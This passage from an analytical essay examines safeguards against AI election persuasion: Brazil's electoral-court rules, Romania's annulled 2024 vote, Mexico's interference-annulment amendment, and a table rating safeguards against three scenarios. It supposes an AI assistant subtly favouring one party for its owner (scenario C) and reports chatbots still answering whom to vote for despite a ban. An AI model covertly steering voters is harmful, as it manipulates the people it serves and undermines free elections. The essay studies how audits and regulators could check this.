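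The court also imposed a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). During that time, nobody may post new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure (O Popular, 2026). Most AI persuasion fades, so a ban on the last few days targets the right period. But the ban only covers fakes of real people, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from arguing with voters about taxes in its own voice.

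The ban on recommendations is easy to test, because anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for. AFP did so a few weeks after the rules came in and found chatbots still answering. That was six months before the vote, so it doesn't show how they behaved in October. An election specialist told Courthouse News that the court had no working arrangement with OpenAI yet and probably wouldn't have one in time. The legal experts quoted by The Rio Times thought the rules put too much burden on social networks and too little on AI developers, were unclear about private messaging, and set fines too low to deter anyone.

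Enforcement also depends on who is in charge. Alexandre de Moraes, who led the court during the 2022 election, intervened often. In *Draft electoral rules suggest a laissez-faire approach to the 2026 vote*, The Brazilian Report expected his successor for the October election, Kassio Nunes Marques, to intervene less.

Even full compliance with the Brazilian rule would stop only the crudest version of scenario C, because an assistant that refuses to name a candidate can still describe one party's hospital plan more favorably than another's. The rule might also prohibit guides like the nonpartisan one that helped voters in California and Texas choose candidates closer to their own views.

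### Romania's annulled election

Rules about labels and fines don't settle what to do if the persuasion has already happened. Romania's Constitutional Court took the drastic step of annulling a presidential election result. Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist whom few people had heard of weeks earlier, had come first on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 2 December the court declined to annul the result, but four days later it did, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024). PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* reports that the ruling was unanimous and came less than two days before the run-off.

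In between, the president had declassified summaries from the intelligence services. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and one user who paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

The judges gave three main reasons: covert promotion had misled voters, it had given one candidate an unfair advantage, and hidden money had broken campaign finance rules. Simina Tănăsescu, the court's president, later called these reasons "extremely solidly anchored" in the constitution, in an interview reported in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). The reasons are close to Schedler's principle that voters should form their preferences freely.

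There was good evidence of undeclared money and coordinated accounts, which are hard to explain innocently, but poor evidence of who directed them. PISM, a Polish research institute, treats the case as proof of Russian interference, whereas Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of it. The Romanian investigative site Snoop also reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

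Nobody established how many votes any of this changed. Georgescu finished 3.8 points ahead of the candidate in third place. TikTok would have had to bring him about one in six of his supporters to get him into the run-off, assuming those voters would otherwise have split among minor candidates or stayed at home. That is possible for a newcomer, since television once cut a new Russian party's vote by nine points. But measuring such an effect takes months and very large samples, and the court had only twelve days to decide.

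The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out principles for such cases the following January. It said courts should cancel elections only in exceptional circumstances, because "the voters must trust that their vote is final", as quoted in JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). The law should state clearly that courts have this power, and courts shouldn't rely solely on classified information when they use it, according to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025). The people affected should be able to present their own evidence. The Commission also found it unusual that the Romanian court had acted on its own initiative, G4Media reports.

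The Venice Commission declined to judge the ruling, but both sides have claimed its support. Tănăsescu said it had backed the court, while *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the ruling violated the Commission's standards. The court's conduct does seem to be in tension with the Commission's principles, because the court acted unprompted, relied on summaries of secret reports, and reversed its own decision within four days.

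Romania voted again in May 2025. Officials had barred Georgescu from standing, and George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round but lost the second to Nicușor Dan. Simion asked the court to annul that result, alleging foreign interference, and the judges refused. The court may well have been right both to cancel the earlier election and to let this one stand, but cancelling an election over online persuasion gives later losers a reason to ask for the same.

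Officials could have responded earlier and more mildly by demanding the candidate's accounts in early November. Voters could then have judged the answer for themselves. When a candidate has a large online campaign but declares no spending, a campaign finance regulator can easily spot the discrepancy and doesn't need to know how many minds the campaign changed.

### When the ruling party owns the referee

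Mexico shows how a power to annul elections might be abused. In May 2026, its Congress amended the constitution so that foreign interference can void an election. The definition of interference includes "propaganda", "digital manipulation" and the systematic spread of misinformation (Reuters, *Mexican senate approves amendment so elections can be annulled for foreign interference*, 2026). Almost any modern campaign attracts some of these from abroad. The amendment was in force by October, when President Claudia Sheinbaum defended it as protecting sovereignty. She compared Mexicans who seek foreign backing to the conservatives who brought in Emperor Maximilian in the 1860s (Monroy, *Constitutional Reforms Strengthen the Defense of Mexican Sovereignty, Sheinbaum Says*, 2026).

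Fear of foreign interference is reasonable in a country next to the United States, but it matters who decides whether to void an election because of it. Mexico News Daily's *Congress passes reform allowing elections to be voided for foreign interference* reports that Mexico's Congress passed such a reform and also allowed the electoral judges who would rule on these claims to seek re-election. Arturo Sarukhan, a former Mexican ambassador, argues in AS/COA's *A Red Flag in Mexico's Democratic Backsliding* that the law gives the ruling party, Morena, a powerful tool. Mejía (2026), in *La nulidad electoral como reserva de poder*, expects Morena to use it to dispute results that go against it. Nobody can properly test that prediction before the June 2027 midterm elections.

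The main objection to every safeguard here is that a government able to control elections can also capture the regulator. Mexico's recent history supports this objection, because the safeguards under pressure are largely the ones that weakened the PRI's hold on power. In November 2026, the lower house backed a cut of about $320 million to the electoral authority's budget (The Rio Times' *Mexico's Election Agency Faces US$320M Cut* (2026)). Sheinbaum also plans to try again after the midterms to reduce parties' public funding and abolish party-list seats (The Rio Times' *Sheinbaum to Retry Mexico Election Overhaul* (2026)).

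Morena got this far partly by using a gap in an older safeguard. The constitution caps a party's share of seats at eight percentage points above its share of the vote, but the cap applies to each party separately, and Morena ran with two allies. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* explains that they spread their winning candidates among the three parties, so that no party broke the limit even though the bloc's share of seats exceeded its share of the vote by more than twice the limit. The electoral authorities allowed this. After some defections in the Senate, the bloc had two thirds of both chambers, and in October 2024 it barred the courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. The two-thirds requirement for approving electoral councillors had protected the opposition only while it held more than a third of the seats.

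The objection is weaker than it sounds. The PRI accepted an independent electoral authority because it needed people to believe in its victories. A democracy can set one up before any party can refuse, since governments don't start out in control of every institution. In scenario B, by definition, the courts and the electoral authority still work when the persuasion begins.

Some safeguards are also beyond a government's reach. Orbán's allies could dismiss complaints to the Hungarian election commission, but they had no say over Meta's decision to stop selling political advertisements. A university abroad can audit an AI assistant as easily as one at home. This favours safeguards that many people can check, such as published tests and sponsor labels, over those that depend on one body's decision. If a ruling party captures one auditor, others can repeat the audit, but a party that captures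 a court with the power to cancel elections may be able to stay in office indefinitely.

### Testing the safeguards against the three scenarios

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has yet used most of these measures against AI persuasion.

| Safeguard | A. Captured media | B. Government's AI persuasion | C. Owner's AI persuasion | Danger if the government captures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
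| Independent electoral authority | Large help | Some help, by policing public money | Little | High, since it runs the vote |
| Public funding and donation limits | Large help | Some help, by evening out reach | Little, since the owner needs no donations | Medium |
| Equal access for parties | Large help | Some help | Little | Medium |
| Independent vote count | Stops fraud only | None | None | Low |
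| Limits on ownership | Some help | Little | Some help, by shrinking each owner's audience | High, since it can break up critics |
| Labels that name the sponsor | Little | Large help if the persuasion is covert | Little, since the owner is its own sponsor | Low |
| Open audits of assistants | Little | Some help, if the government leans on AI companies | Large help | Low |
| Separation of owners from politics | Some help | Some help | Some help, but only against open deals | Medium |
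| Records for researchers | Little | Some help | Some help | High if they identify users |
| Power to annul elections | Little, since the government may control the court | Risky | Risky | Very high |

The measures with the best record, an independent authority and fair funding, were designed to restrain a ruling party. They would still be worth having in scenario B, because a government that uses chatbots to reach millions of voters has to pay for them, and auditors can trace the spending. An opposition with similar funds could reply to the same voters.

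These safeguards would help much less in Scenario C, because the owner of an assistant takes no public money, buys no airtime and has no seat to lose. Audits are the most promising measure there, but they work only if a bad result has consequences. Voters who read that their assistant favours one party might switch assistants or discount what it tells them, as Venezuelan viewers may have done with television. They might also keep using it because it is good at everything else. In that case, a regulator would need the power to order changes to the assistant's political answers, and a government that captured the regulator could give those orders itself.
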